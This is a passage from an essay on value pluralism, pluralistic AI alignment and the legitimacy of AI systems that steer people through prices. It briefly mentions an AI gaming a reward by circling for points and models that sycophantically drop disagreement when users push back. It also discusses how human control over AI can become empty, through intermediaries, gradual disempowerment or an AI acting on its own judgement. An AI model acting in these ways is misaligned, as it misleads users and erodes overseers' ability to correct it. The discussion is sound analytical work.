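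Joseph Raz, the perfectionist who wanted states to make good options cheaper, defined the idea more exactly in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. Suppose a woman could become a lawyer or a clarinettist and thinks neither career better. If the two were exactly equal, another $100 a year for lawyers should make law the better choice, so if she still thinks neither is better, they were not equal.

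Raz also thought that refusing some trades is part of having certain goods. Someone willing to work out how much money she would take to drop a friend is not much of a friend. A system that calculates what discount would persuade the shopper to put off seeing her sister may therefore be wrong about what the visit is worth to her, even if it correctly predicts which offer she would accept.

Pluralism differs from relativism, which Berlin compared to one person liking coffee and another liking champagne, with nothing more to say. Pluralists think that health and friendship really are good, and that someone who cares about neither is missing something. They can also rank many options, such as a friendship above ten minutes of extra sleep, but they think some pairs of options have no ranking.

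Pluralism is also different from disagreement between people, which is where the case for neutrality began. People can disagree about a question that has a right answer, such as the age of the Earth. And the shopper would still have to choose between sleep and her sister even if everyone in town shared her values.

### Whether one objective needs one ranking

A system that steers many markets toward a single goal has to weigh goods such as sleep and companionship against each other, and it needs a rate of exchange between them to do so consistently. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a formula that turns several scores into one number a commensurating function. If pluralists are right, nothing about sleep or companionship determines the rate in this formula, so it has to come from the system's designers or its training data. The system then applies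 the same rate to shoppers in every market it steers.

Sorensen and colleagues admit that benchmarks built on such formulas, and most of machine learning, are incompatible with the view that people cannot trade values off against each other. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, similarly argues that reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, suits moral theories that add up good results. It is harder to fit to rights, which forbid some trades however large the gain. The choice of method may therefore favour some moral views before anyone has chosen the AI's values.

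Monists, who think all goods share one scale, reply that any choice reveals a ranking. If the shopper stays up with her sister, she has shown that company counts for more tonight. A steering system also has to set some price, even if its designers think goods share no common scale.

A system without a common rate for trading one value against another also wastes things that people value. Suppose it sets food prices so that people gain two hours of sleep for each evening with friends they lose. A taxi surcharge would gain them five hours for each evening lost, but the system leaves taxis alone. If it steered taxis instead of food, people could lose the same number of evenings and gain three more hours of sleep for each one.

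This is a good argument for having a consistent rate, but it doesn't show that any particular rate is correct. A system that values an evening at one hour of sleep can avoid waste, and so can one that values it at ten. Choosing an option doesn't show that it was better, either. The woman who becomes a clarinettist had equally good reason to become a lawyer, and by choosing she partly decides what kind of life she will have. When a system picks the rate, it makes that decision for everyone it steers. The monist therefore seems right that the system must use a consistent rate, which gives people more reason to care who chooses it.

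### Two households and three policies

Suppose a system can choose one of three policies for two neighbouring households. Each policy has a score for health and another for conviviality, meaning time spent enjoying other people's company. One household weights health at 0.8 and conviviality at 0.2, and the other does the reverse.

| Policy | Health | Conviviality | Value to the health-minded household | Value to the convivial household | Sum | Lower of the two |
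|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 12 | 3.6 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 12 | 3.6 |

A system that maximises the sum picks A or C, because each totals 12 and B totals 10. Under both A and C, one household gets 8.4 and the other gets 3.6. A system that protects whoever is worse off picks B.

Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas that ranges between these two rules. A setting called alpha controls how much inequality counts. At zero, the formula takes the average, and as alpha grows without limit, the result comes to depend only on the worst-off person. In this example, A scores 5.04 to B's 5 when alpha is 2, and B scores higher only when alpha is above about 2.1. Neither household's values determine what alpha should be.

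B is fair in one sense, but no household would choose it for itself, because either A or C gives it at least 6 whatever its weights. Taking turns would be better for both households than B, since a month of A followed by a month of C averages 6 for each. That works only if a good month makes up for a bad one, which may be true of parties but is less likely for health.

These sums are valid only if a point represents the same amount of value for both households. If the convivial household reported double its true values, C would total 20.4 and A 15.6, and the household would get its way by exaggerating.

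Steering each household separately avoids the conflict. One gets A, the other gets C, and both get 8.4. This works for frozen dinners but not for goods the households share. If the convivial household plays music in the garden until one in the morning, the other can't buy a quiet street for itself. Some goods are shared less obviously. If the system moves most of the town to early dinners, the local restaurant may stop serving late, and the convivial household will lose its evenings there, however low the prices it is offered.

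A pluralist would add that a household may not have exact weights. Suppose one family finds any weight on health between 0.4 and 0.6 reasonable. At 0.4 it should prefer C, by 6.8 to 5.2, and at 0.6 it should prefer A by the same margin. B is never the best option in this range, so the system can rule it out for this family, but it has no basis for choosing between A and C. It could offer both and let the family decide.

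### What an AI could be aligned with

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, compares several views of what an AI should follow. The simplest is a person's instructions. If the shopper tells the app to get her more sleep and it takes her literally, it might refuse to sell her anything after nine. Gabriel mentions an AI trained to score points in a boat-racing game, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An AI that understood what people intend would avoid such mistakes, but people can intend foolish or harmful things. They also have no intentions about most of the prices a steering system would set.

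Revealed preferences, which people's choices seem to show, would give the app more information. Apart from the errors that the steering is meant to correct, Gabriel raises two problems with them. People have preferences about how others live, so a household might pay to have its neighbours in bed by ten, and a system that counted this preference would reduce the neighbours' freedom. People also adapt to hardship, and someone who has had few opportunities may have learned to want little. A system that learned from her orders would keep offering her little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that preferences may be underspecified, like those of the family with no exact weights.

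An AI might instead follow idealised preferences, such as the debiased preferences that libertarian paternalists appeal to. Gabriel objects that information and clear reasoning are compatible with almost any aim, including harmful ones. A well-informed person could still spend her life counting blades of grass and neglect her health and friends.

The most ambitious version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. In 2004 he proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI would act where these wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

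That restriction partly answers the pluralist's objection. If the two households would still disagree about A and C after that reflection, the AI should not choose between them. But then it could offer little guidance on most prices. The proposal also works only if there is one right way to extrapolate. The shopper might come to value company more if she first imagined losing her sister, but value sleep more if she first imagined falling ill.

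Gabriel also considers people's objective interests. He thinks people disagree less about the ingredients of well-being than about what it is rational to want. But his list of ingredients includes both health and social relationships, so an AI that promoted well-being would still have to choose between A and C.

Gabriel's own answer is that AI should follow principles that people with different values could accept. Even if someone discovered the true moral theory, he argues, evidence and reason would not persuade everyone of it, so building it into AI would impose it on those who disagreed. He looks at three ways to find fair principles:

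- People may already agree on some principles for different reasons. Human rights are the best candidate, with support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But rights against being harmed have wide support and leave most choices open, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance and have less support.
- People could ask what they would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", John Rawls's device for choosing principles without knowing one's own values or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might want it to benefit the worst-off most.
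- People could combine their views by adding them up or by voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow and others have proved that no rule for combining people's rankings meets a few mild conditions all at once.

In the household example, someone behind the veil, who doesn't know which household she will belong to, should want separate steering for goods that are not shared, because it guarantees her 8.4. For shared goods, the choice depends on how cautious she is, because A has an average value of 6 but could leave her with 3.6, while B guarantees 5. Fair principles therefore settle some of what a steering system should do, but not which shared goods it should choose, where the households most need an answer.

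### Pluralistic alignment

Developers of language models face a version of the same problem. A common training method rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Sorensen and colleagues object that this method aims at an average preference and treats differences between people as noise. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls this traditional approach value monism.

Sorensen and colleagues define three alternatives. Suppose the shopper asks whether to go to bed early or stay up with her sister.

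- An Overton-pluralistic model gives her every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public finds acceptable.
- A steerable model answers from whatever perspective she asks for, such as her doctor's or her religion's.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in some chosen population would give it.

They also found signs that training models to please raters makes them less pluralistic. They compared models' answers to opinion surveys with people's answers, using a distance that is zero when the two match. For one version of Google's Gemma, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 before this training to 0.52 after it, and it rose for nearly all the other models they tested. Those models are now old, but *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reviews other studies that also found a narrower range of views after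 such training.

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) review 70 works and argue that a claim of pluralism means little unless it specifies whose preferences count. They show how an accurate average can hide large errors. Suppose 80% of one half of a town and 20% of the other half prefer early nights. A system that swapped the two figures would still correctly predict 50% for the whole town, but it would put the surcharges on the wrong people.

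*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) raises a different problem. A model can express many views across its users and still drop its disagreement with each of them as soon as they push back. For example, an assistant might tell early risers that sleep matters most and night owls that time with other people does. It would look pluralistic to a researcher who pooled its answers, but neither group would hear a reason to reconsider its view.

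These methods suit conversational systems better than systems that set prices. An assistant can explain three views about sleep, but the app has to charge the shopper one price for the pizza. Of the three kinds of pluralism, steerability applies best to pricing, because each household could choose the weights behind its own prices.

### Thick models of value

Letting households choose their weights helps little if the system misunderstands what they care about. Researchers from the Meaning Alignment Institute and several universities argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) that the usual ways of recording values leave out too much. A preference ordering shows that someone chose to keep scrolling, but not whether she was enjoying her friends' news or couldn't stop. Written principles are too loose. An AI told to be helpful might give a student the answers to a take-home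 exam, refuse to give them, or explain the ideas behind them, and could defend any of these as help.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which record why something matters to a person and how it connects to the rest of her life. Such a model would distinguish lasting values from fads, addictions and social pressure. They compare it to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what people say.

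Their main example is an experiment by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues on how ChatGPT should answer difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. An AI interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to when choosing an answer. Some who began by quoting the Bible ended by saying that she should be able to talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser, and the researchers combined the judgements into a "moral graph" that showed which values ranked highest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

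That is encouraging for questions on which people's slogans differ more than their values do. The sleep and company example is harder, because both are plainly values and people disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. Edelman and colleagues suggest looking for a third value that explains when each should come first, as respect might for honesty and tact. A pluralist would doubt that such a value always exists. "A flourishing life", for instance, covers both sleep and company but doesn't determine whether to choose A or C.

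Edelman and colleagues say their approach imposes no particular vision of how to live. That seems too strong, because the model's grammar affects what counts as a value. If the model classifies the shopper's late pizza as a fleeting preference and her early nights as a value, that classification largely settles the matter before she sets any weights. They do want people to be able to inspect and contest these models, which would let her object. They also describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

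### Competition between misaligned AIs

Perhaps no single AI has to get a person's values right. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that several AIs with the wrong goals can together serve a user as well as one with the right goals, provided that some weighted average of the AIs' goals is close to the user's.

In their example, a doctor consults AIs sponsored by different drug companies. Each AI promotes patients' recovery but also favours its sponsor's drug. The biases point in different directions, so averaging cancels them out and leaves the goal the AIs share, which is patients' recovery.

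The household example shows why the result holds. Suppose one AI optimizes only for health and another only for conviviality, and both advise the health-minded household, which chooses the policy itself. The household's interests equal 0.8 times the first AI's goal plus 0.2 times the second's.

1. Each AI settles on a way of giving advice. Suppose they reach an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its own advice, but the household does worse than it would with a perfect adviser.
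2. Either AI could start giving perfect advice, and the household would then choose what is best for it.
3. Since neither AI wants to do this, each must be doing at least as well already.
4. The household's interests are a weighted average of the two AIs' goals, so it must also be doing at least as well already, which contradicts the first step.

If the weighted average is off by at most some small amount, the household loses at most twice that amount.

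In simulations, the best weighted mix of 100 AI personas had about half the error of the best single persona on ethical judgements and less than a third of its error on film ratings. A simple average did badly, so diversity alone doesn't make a simple average of AIs reliable. The film ratings came from people, but a language model stood in for the human in the ethics test.

The theorem assumes that the AIs have settled into an equilibrium, which can be very hard even to compute. It also assumes that the AIs commit to a way of behaving and that the user understands their advice and makes the best use of it. Collina and colleagues acknowledge these limits and note that they modelled only one set of interests, whereas real users differ. A pluralist would also doubt that the shopper has the single scale of value that the theorem is meant to protect.

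If every AI is biased toward higher household spending, that bias doesn't cancel out, because all the weighted averages share it. The theorem is also limited to AIs that give advice. An AI that sets prices changes what the household can afford, and good advice from a rival AI won't reverse a price increase.

### The coverage trilemma

Researchers can test whether current AI models cover the range of people's values. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, gave 1,649 American adults and a set of leading language models the same ten dilemmas. Each dilemma set two of five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity) against each other. In one, a user with little savings has had a bad day and wants help writing a letter resigning immediately. The AI can write it, which respects the user's autonomy, or first go through the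 user's finances and alternatives, which the researchers count as helpfulness.

| Value | People who put it first | Models that put it first (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% | 9 |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 7 |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 0 |
| Equity | 7.6% | 7 |

About 37% of participants had a first priority that no model shared. The models' combined range covered only about 2% of the participants' range by volume, but this exaggerates the gap, because the five weights vary in four dimensions and the models spanned about 39% of the participants' spread along each one. Still, 60% of participants gave autonomy more weight than any model did, so no weighted average of the models could match them. If these measurements are a fair guide to people's interests, the condition that Collina and colleagues need fails for most people.

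The trilemma concerns a developer that can afford only a limited set of models. It wants to stay within its budget, give each person about the best fit the set allows, and leave no group much further from its ideal than another. Mitic and colleagues prove that it can't do all three if every affordable set leaves a large enough gap between groups. That condition already contains most of the conclusion, so the measurements matter more than the proof. With three models, the set that is best on average has one each for safety, honesty and autonomy. As in the household example, the choice with the best total serves some people poorly. It cuts people's average distance from their ideal from 0.140 to 0.032, but raises it from 0.175 to 0.215 for those who put equity first.

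These distances depend on a questionable assumption. Mitic and colleagues score fit as a sum, so a person who puts safety slightly ahead of honesty would be happiest with a model that prioritized only safety. Then five models, each prioritizing a single value, would suit everybody perfectly and the trilemma would disappear. But people who want a balance of values need models that mix them. The finding that no model put autonomy or helpfulness first doesn't depend on this assumption, but it applies only to these ten dilemmas and to the models' default behaviour, which might well change if a user asked for more autonomy.

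### Background rules instead of managed outcomes

All these proposals assume that the AI should aim at good results for each person. Yudkowsky questions this in his 2009 essay *Free to Optimize*. He starts with the legal principle that courts should follow precedent, even when a judge could improve on it. Predictable law, he says, lets people plan and improve their own lives.

He then imagines a powerful AI whose goal is for someone to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250. Her effort made no difference to how much she ended up with, even though she seems to have earned nearly all of it herself, because the AI would have given her the full million if it had predicted that she would do nothing. An AI that gave her $1,000,000 outright and left any further earnings to her would have helped her more and controlled her less, because every dollar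 she earned would have added to her total.

A surcharge could work either way. Suppose the app adjusts the surcharge to keep the shopper at six late pizzas a month. It lowers the surcharge when she cuts back on her own and raises it when she has a hard month, so she ends up near six whatever she does. If the app instead charges 30 cents after ten o'clock and publishes the rule, whether she orders twice or twelve times depends on her own choices and effort.

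Yudkowsky suggests that a powerful AI should improve the rules people live under, keep them stable and simple enough to understand, and otherwise leave people alone. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes such an AI as setting up better rules and then fading into the background. This suits pluralism because the AI would not need to decide whether sleep or company matters more for each person. But it would give up much of what personal corrective prices could gain, since the same fixed rule would apply to the shopper and her neighbour.

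One commenter on the essay doubted that the rules could stay simple. Rules that produced the improvements people want might be too complicated to apply without intelligence, and people would then be living under a mind they didn't understand. Yudkowsky notes that modern law already fails his test, because nobody can know all of it. Simple rules also favour some ways of living over others. For example, a ban on loud music after eleven suits households that value health better than households that value socialising.

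### Whether pluralism is itself a conception of the good

Some people reject pluralism. A devout household may believe that one religious way of life is best for everyone and that prices should help people follow it. A strict utilitarian may believe that only happiness matters, so sleep and companionship can be measured on the same scale. A system designed to keep many ways of life open treats both views as options, though their holders don't see them that way. Sorensen and colleagues give "pluralism as a value itself" as one of their reasons for building pluralistic AI. To the devout household, the system is then imposing another conception of the good.

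A perfectionist like Raz can accept the charge and reply that pluralism is true. Gabriel offers a way to avoid the charge. His case for fair principles requires people to accept less than value pluralism does. It rests on the fact that people disagree, so a monist could accept it while remaining sure that everybody else is wrong. But it also rests on the conviction that people are free and equal, which the devout household may not share either.

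The burdens on each side differ, though. If each household sets the weights for its own prices, the devout household can give its religion all the weight and live as it thinks right. It loses only the power to steer what its neighbours eat, whereas the system it would prefer would take that choice away from the neighbours themselves. This difference is a strong reason to let households set their own weights wherever goods are not shared. It doesn't apply to the street at midnight, which is shared, so a pluralist who picks A, B or C imposes a ranking on somebody just as a monist would.

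## Who may authorise the steering, and under what conditions

Households that disagree about noise at midnight share one street, so somebody has to decide between them. A steering system might decide well, but whether that would give its operator the right to decide is a separate question.

### Whether good results give a right to rule

The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks good results are not enough to justify power. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2025), he asks what people use power for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to hold it. He thinks most efforts to align AI with human values address only the first question.

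Suppose a grocer's app steers a whole town and does it well. Nothing binds the grocer to keep doing so, so residents still risk unjustified interference. He decides what is good for them, and they have no such say over him. They can also no longer decide together the terms on which they live. Lazar calls the values at stake liberty, relational equality and collective self-determination. He accepts that a grave emergency can override them, but thinks such cases should be rare.

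His example of good decisions without authority is the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to review its moderation of posts. He finds its rulings often reasonable and its procedures apparently impeccable, but its power comes from a decision the company made alone.

Instrumentalists reply that power is a tool, and that whoever will use it best should hold it. The philosopher Richard Arneson defends democracy in this way, as the system most likely to produce just results. On his view, if another system reliably did better, it would have the stronger claim to rule.

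Joseph Raz also judges authority by its results, but separately for each person. Roughly, an authority is legitimate for someone if she would act better on her own reasons by following it than by judging for herself, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice about a dose. The app might then have authority over a shopper who misjudges her evenings but not over a neighbour who judges his well. Raz adds that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Whether to stay up with an unhappy sister may be one of them.

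Instrumentalism also needs an agreed way to score results. In the example of the two households, policy A is better than policy C only if health matters more than conviviality, which is what the households dispute. An operator that claims authority to settle such disputes because it gets the best results has already assumed how they should be settled.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI executives argued publicly about a version of the instrumentalist view in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than people can, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills quotes Dario Amodei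 as saying of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but also as expecting "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people then make worse decisions.

Rivals rejected the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

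Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

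All three executives reject government by AI, so their stated positions are closer than their quarrel makes them seem. Amodei distinguishes government by AI from letting an AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. A steering system is hard to classify as either. Setting the price of one pizza is a task, but setting prices in most of a town's shops to change how people live is close to governing, even if the software does the same thing each time.

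Mills reports that supporters of handing over decisions point to self-driving cars. The argument works for cars because people agree on what counts as a crash and that fewer crashes are better, but they don't agree on how many evenings with friends an hour of sleep is worth.

### The kind of power a steering system has

Philosophers have mostly discussed the authority to make laws and give orders, which people can disobey. Nobody can disobey a ranked list of groceries, so Lazar distinguishes two kinds of power. Laws shape people's dealings from outside, while the software through which people deal with each other shapes those dealings from within, by determining which are possible and which are easy.

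Lazar argues that software can reach billions of people and adapt to each of them, and that one executive can change how it treats them all. A matchmaker can also adapt to each client, but has few clients. Language and economic systems also shape what people can do, but no one controls them and they change slowly. Giving one executive control over software with this reach concentrates power, but it also gives people somebody to hold responsible, which they seldom have when they object to an economic system.

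Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a software city whose designers have removed every forbidden option, to show that authority involves more than giving orders. Nobody there can steal, so the city needs no law against theft for residents to obey. Yet residents could still ask what gives the designers the right to decide what is possible. Lazar concludes that the basic question concerns the right to govern, that is, to settle a community's norms and put them into effect.

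Lazar does not count all influence as governing. An advertiser who targets a customer is trying to sell her something, and Lazar thinks such influence needs less justification than power that settles matters between people. By that standard, a single surcharge meant to protect one shopper's sleep may not be governing. But he also considers the range of choices a power affects and how its small effects on many people add up. A system that steers food, credit, travel and entertainment for a whole town would need much stronger authority than any one of its surcharges would.

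### Individual consent

A shopper who tells her own AI agent to charge her extra at night has plainly authorised the charge. Her consent would authorise a grocer's app in the same way only if she knew what the app steers her toward, was free to withdraw, and had a reasonable alternative. Her continued use of the app falls well short of showing that these conditions are met, for reasons Lazar sets out.

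Steering can affect people who refuse it when enough others accept. Suppose a restaurant needs 40 late diners a night to stay open after ten, and has 50. If 15 of them accept an app's discounts for eating early, only 35 remain and the kitchen closes at ten. Those 35 refused the steering and lost their late dinners anyway. If they now take the discount too, that shows only that they prefer a discounted early dinner to a full-price one.

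Consent also means little if the alternatives are poor. A choice between two badly run apps gives authority to neither. Adding a well-run third app doesn't change this, because careless operators would then gain authority from the money a careful one spends on governing well.

Lazar's last objection is that "take it or leave it" terms don't treat users as equals and give them no part in making the rules. This seems weak for an ordinary shop, where people accept fixed terms every day without feeling ruled. It becomes more persuasive as the app becomes harder to avoid.

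### Democratic authorisation

Lazar thinks authority to govern a community must come from that community, through democratic procedures. For a steering system, this seems to require that elected representatives set the objective and cap the charges, that residents can appeal, and that permission to operate lapses unless the representatives renew it. An operator authorised this way would have a better excuse for honest mistakes than a private one, because it would be acting for the community and with its permission.

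A vote can leave the important choice open. A council might instruct a system to promote "health and social life" without saying how to trade one off against the other. Lazar makes a similar complaint about the written principles that AI companies use in training. Anthropic's first set for its model Claude drew on both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, without ranking them, so the model did much of the weighing itself.

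Majorities can also impose their way of life on others. If most people in a town work by day, voters might approve daytime discounts paid for by people who work at night. The vote would give the council a right to decide, but night workers would still need protection from some of its decisions.

A national parliament cannot speak for an app's users in other countries. Even for users within one country, Lazar doubts that a licence is enough to let a private firm govern much of their lives. He compares such firms to employers, whose power over staff the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has criticised even where it is legal.

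### Reasons that everyone could accept

John Rawls held that a state may coerce citizens only under a constitution whose essentials they could not reasonably reject. A similar standard for steering would require the operator to justify each objective with reasons that a nurse, a churchgoer and a jogger could all accept. A charge for noise or carbon might meet this standard, but a surcharge to protect a shopper's sleep against her wishes usually would not, because it relies on the contested ranking that the graded test for imposing a way of life is designed to detect.

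Lazar thinks software makes this standard harder to meet. Lawmakers can leave how people spend their evenings unregulated, which leaves people free without endorsing what they do. Software lets people do only what its designers have made possible, and a shopping app has to rank everything it sells. Designers therefore have many more choices to justify, and less excuse for blaming users for the results.

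This is more convincing for rankings than for prices, because a uniform price based on costs comes fairly close to the law's silence.

Shared reasons also don't determine who should act on them. A grocer, a ministry and a charity might all have the same excellent reasons to charge for noise, but that doesn't give all three the right to do it.

### Freedom from unchecked power

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. On this republican view, people are free only if they control the power that others have over them. A steering operator who has treated everybody well for ten years is still like the kindly master if nobody could stop the operator from changing course.

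Andreas Schmidt applied this idea to governments in his 2017 article *The Power to Nudge*. He grants that nudging could let officials impose their will on citizens, but argues that it need not if the nudges are transparent and democratically controlled. He adds that companies already nudge people in opaque and uncontrolled ways, and that public nudges can counteract this. Reducing uncontrolled power might then require more public nudging.

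Lazar shares much of the republicans' concern but rejects their ideal, because he thinks people can only reduce the risk of wrongful interference, not rule it out. He also thinks Pettit's single value obscures the differences between liberty, equality and self-determination. Schmidt's argument works well for a pension default that everyone can read about, but in practice citizens would struggle to control 10,000 personal price lists that they can't see.

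### Public approval of nudges

Governments sometimes point out that people like nudges. Sunstein and Lucia Reisch surveyed six European countries and found majority support for most of the nudges that democracies had adopted or were seriously considering, though support was lower in Hungary and Denmark. Their later surveys found very high approval in China and South Korea and more caution in Japan.

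Survey answers about nudges depend partly on what people think of the nudge's aim. David Tannenbaum and colleagues found that Americans judged the same technique more ethical when the example served a political cause they favoured. The surveys by Sunstein and Reisch asked about single policies, such as calorie labels, so they are weak evidence of how people would judge a price that changes each night for each person.

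People's approval of the steering, even if sincere, does not authorise it. A woman may love what her neighbour has done to her garden, but he still had no right to enter it without her permission. Approval from 80% of a town also doesn't give the other 20% a reason to accept the steering, whereas a fair vote might.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense of a widespread belief that power is exercised rightfully. Performing well is not enough for legitimacy in this sense either. Social media gave people far more ways to speak and organise, yet many of them came to question why a few firms should set the rules. Abiri expects the same to happen with AI, and thinks even a perfectly benevolent system could face a full crisis of legitimacy.

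Abiri proposes that institutions people already recognise should write the rules, that explanations should take forms familiar to the people affected, and that everyone should be able to get an impartial review of a decision. These measures would also help with legitimacy in the sense of a right to rule, because they let people check power as well as believe in it. But procedures alone can't supply that right. If the grocer set up an appeals panel, he would treat shoppers more fairly, but he still wouldn't have explained why he should influence their bedtimes.

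### Publicity when everyone is steered differently

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein borrow a publicity principle from Rawls, under which officials should not adopt a policy they could not or would not defend in public. An operator could satisfy this principle by announcing an admirable aim, even if nobody could see what the system did to achieve it.

Laws are public partly because most of them depend on people knowing what they require and complying. This publicity also lets people criticise laws, or break them openly and invite others to join in. Lazar calls these benefits "accidental virtues". A steering system works whether or not anybody knows its rules, so somebody has to design it to make them public.

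Koralus argues that personalised nudges are a problem even by Sunstein's own standards, because Sunstein says that officials owe citizens transparency, and people nudged in different ways have no shared experience to debate. Koralus also thinks that letting the system revise its own model of the world and its values would not help, because this would weaken democratic control further.

A town-wide average would not solve the problem. Suppose 200 of a town's 1,000 shoppers work nights, and the system adds an average of $18 a month to their bills and takes an average of $4.50 off everyone else's. The increases and the discounts each total $3,600 a month, so the operator could truthfully report that its average effect on bills is zero. A night worker who looked only at her own bill would not know that other night workers were paying more too.

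To let people debate the policy as a whole, the operator would have to disclose at least the following:

- The objective, including its weights and the date of every change. "Promoting well-being" gives people little to argue about, but they could dispute a rule that counts an evening with friends as worth two hours of sleep.
- The average push on each group, in both prices and rankings. Outsiders should be able to choose the groups, because the operator may never have thought of comparing night workers with everybody else.
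- Each person's own price history, showing the ordinary price, the adjustment and the reason for it. The nurse could then see that she had paid $240 extra in a year, and could appeal if the reason was wrong.

The notice that New York requires on personalised prices includes none of this. Full disclosure has drawbacks. Averages for very small groups could reveal what individuals buy, so the operator would have to leave some out. Sellers would also adapt their products to the published weights. Koralus warns that any central set of criteria invites this, and notes that agencies already sell help with appearing in ChatGPT's answers. Published tax law has a similar problem, because accountants look for loopholes in it, but few people would prefer that it be secret.

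Income tax also suggests a partial answer to Koralus. People pay very different amounts but can still debate the tax because they can all read the same schedule. They could debate personal prices in a similar way if those prices followed a published formula that people could understand. If the prices came from a model that even its designers could not explain, disclosure would show residents the results but not the rule behind them.

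### How formal control can become empty

A council could have every formal power over a steering system and still not control it. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) illustrates this with imperial China, where emperors kept the final say but could lose control to intermediaries because they could not read everything officials sent them. Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who began as messengers came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. Under the Ming, secretaries drafted the emperor's replies, and approving a draft was much easier than writing another.

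A town council that reviewed its steering system once a year could end up in the same position. If the system wrote the annual report and sorted the complaints, councillors could approve the report in an afternoon, but checking it might take them months. Niu points to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm flagged families as likely frauds. Case officers could in theory review each file, but the flag was almost impossible to overcome.

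Niu also compared ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and digitised administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. Because the records include only incidents that became public, this might mean that such governments handle failures out of public view, but it might equally mean that they have fewer failures. The historical and administrative cases are better evidence for the argument than these data. Niu proposes deliberately adding friction so that officials can check what the system left out before they approve its drafts.

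Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a broader way in which people could lose control. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because economies and states need human work. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. The argument then runs as follows:

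1. AI replaces most human labour, so people lose wages and the power to strike.
2. With less money to spend, they have less influence over what firms produce.
3. States that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to represent their citizens.
4. Firms use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder to restore any of these controls.

This can happen without an AI rebelling or a company planning it. Suppose a power company earns $95 million of its $100 million revenue from households. If households move a fifth of their spending elsewhere to protest how the company steers its customers, it loses $19 million. If data centres later provide $80 million of the same revenue, losing a fifth of household spending costs it only $4 million. Households are as free to leave as before, but the company has less financial reason to respond.

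The argument is about incentives, and its conclusion is not inevitable. Governments court pensioners, who do little paid work, because they vote. But many other people in those societies still work, so the example can't show that votes would be enough if hardly anyone did. The danger would be greater under the arrangement Amodei once suggested, in which AI systems decide what to reward people for, because a household could hardly boycott the source of its own income. This is a reason to settle the terms of a steering system while people still have economic power to bargain with.

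### The four possible operators compared

The four operators differ in how people could contest the steering, leave it or reverse it.

| Operator | Contest | Exit | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Elections, courts and appeals | Very hard, since it may mean moving away | Possible by law, but often slow |
| Seller | Complaints and regulators, but no vote | Easy if a comparable shop doesn't steer | As quick as the seller likes, and the steering can return just as quickly |
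| The shopper's own agent | She changes her instructions | She switches it off | Immediate, though habits may last |
| An AI acting on its own judgement | Unclear, since nobody chose the policy | Depends on where it operates | Depends on whether someone notices and can still stop it |

The shopper's own agent has the best claim to steer her purchases, provided that she really controls it. But her consent covers only herself, so her agent can't decide how late the neighbours may play music. For shared goods, a democratic government has the best claim, because it can give the people affected a vote and a way to appeal. It is also the hardest operator to escape, so disclosure and protection for minorities matter more.

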